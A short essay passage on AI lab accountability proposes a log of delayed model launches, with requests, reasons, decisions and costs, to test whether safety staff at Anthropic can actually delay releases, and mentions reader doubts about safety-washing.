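The last test would be a log of delayed launches. Anthropic has disclosed a few delays, including one to the first Claude. *The Deferral Trap* reports that on April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. But a few announced delays cannot show how often safety staff asked for more time and did not get it.

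When Amodei announced the training delay, one reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could know that it was not safety-washing. Anthropic might just have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have anyway. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. A log would be more reliable if the company gave evaluators its planned dates in advance, then recorded every request for a delay, the reason, the decision and the estimated cost. The refused requests would be the most useful entries, and the ones a company is least likely to announce.
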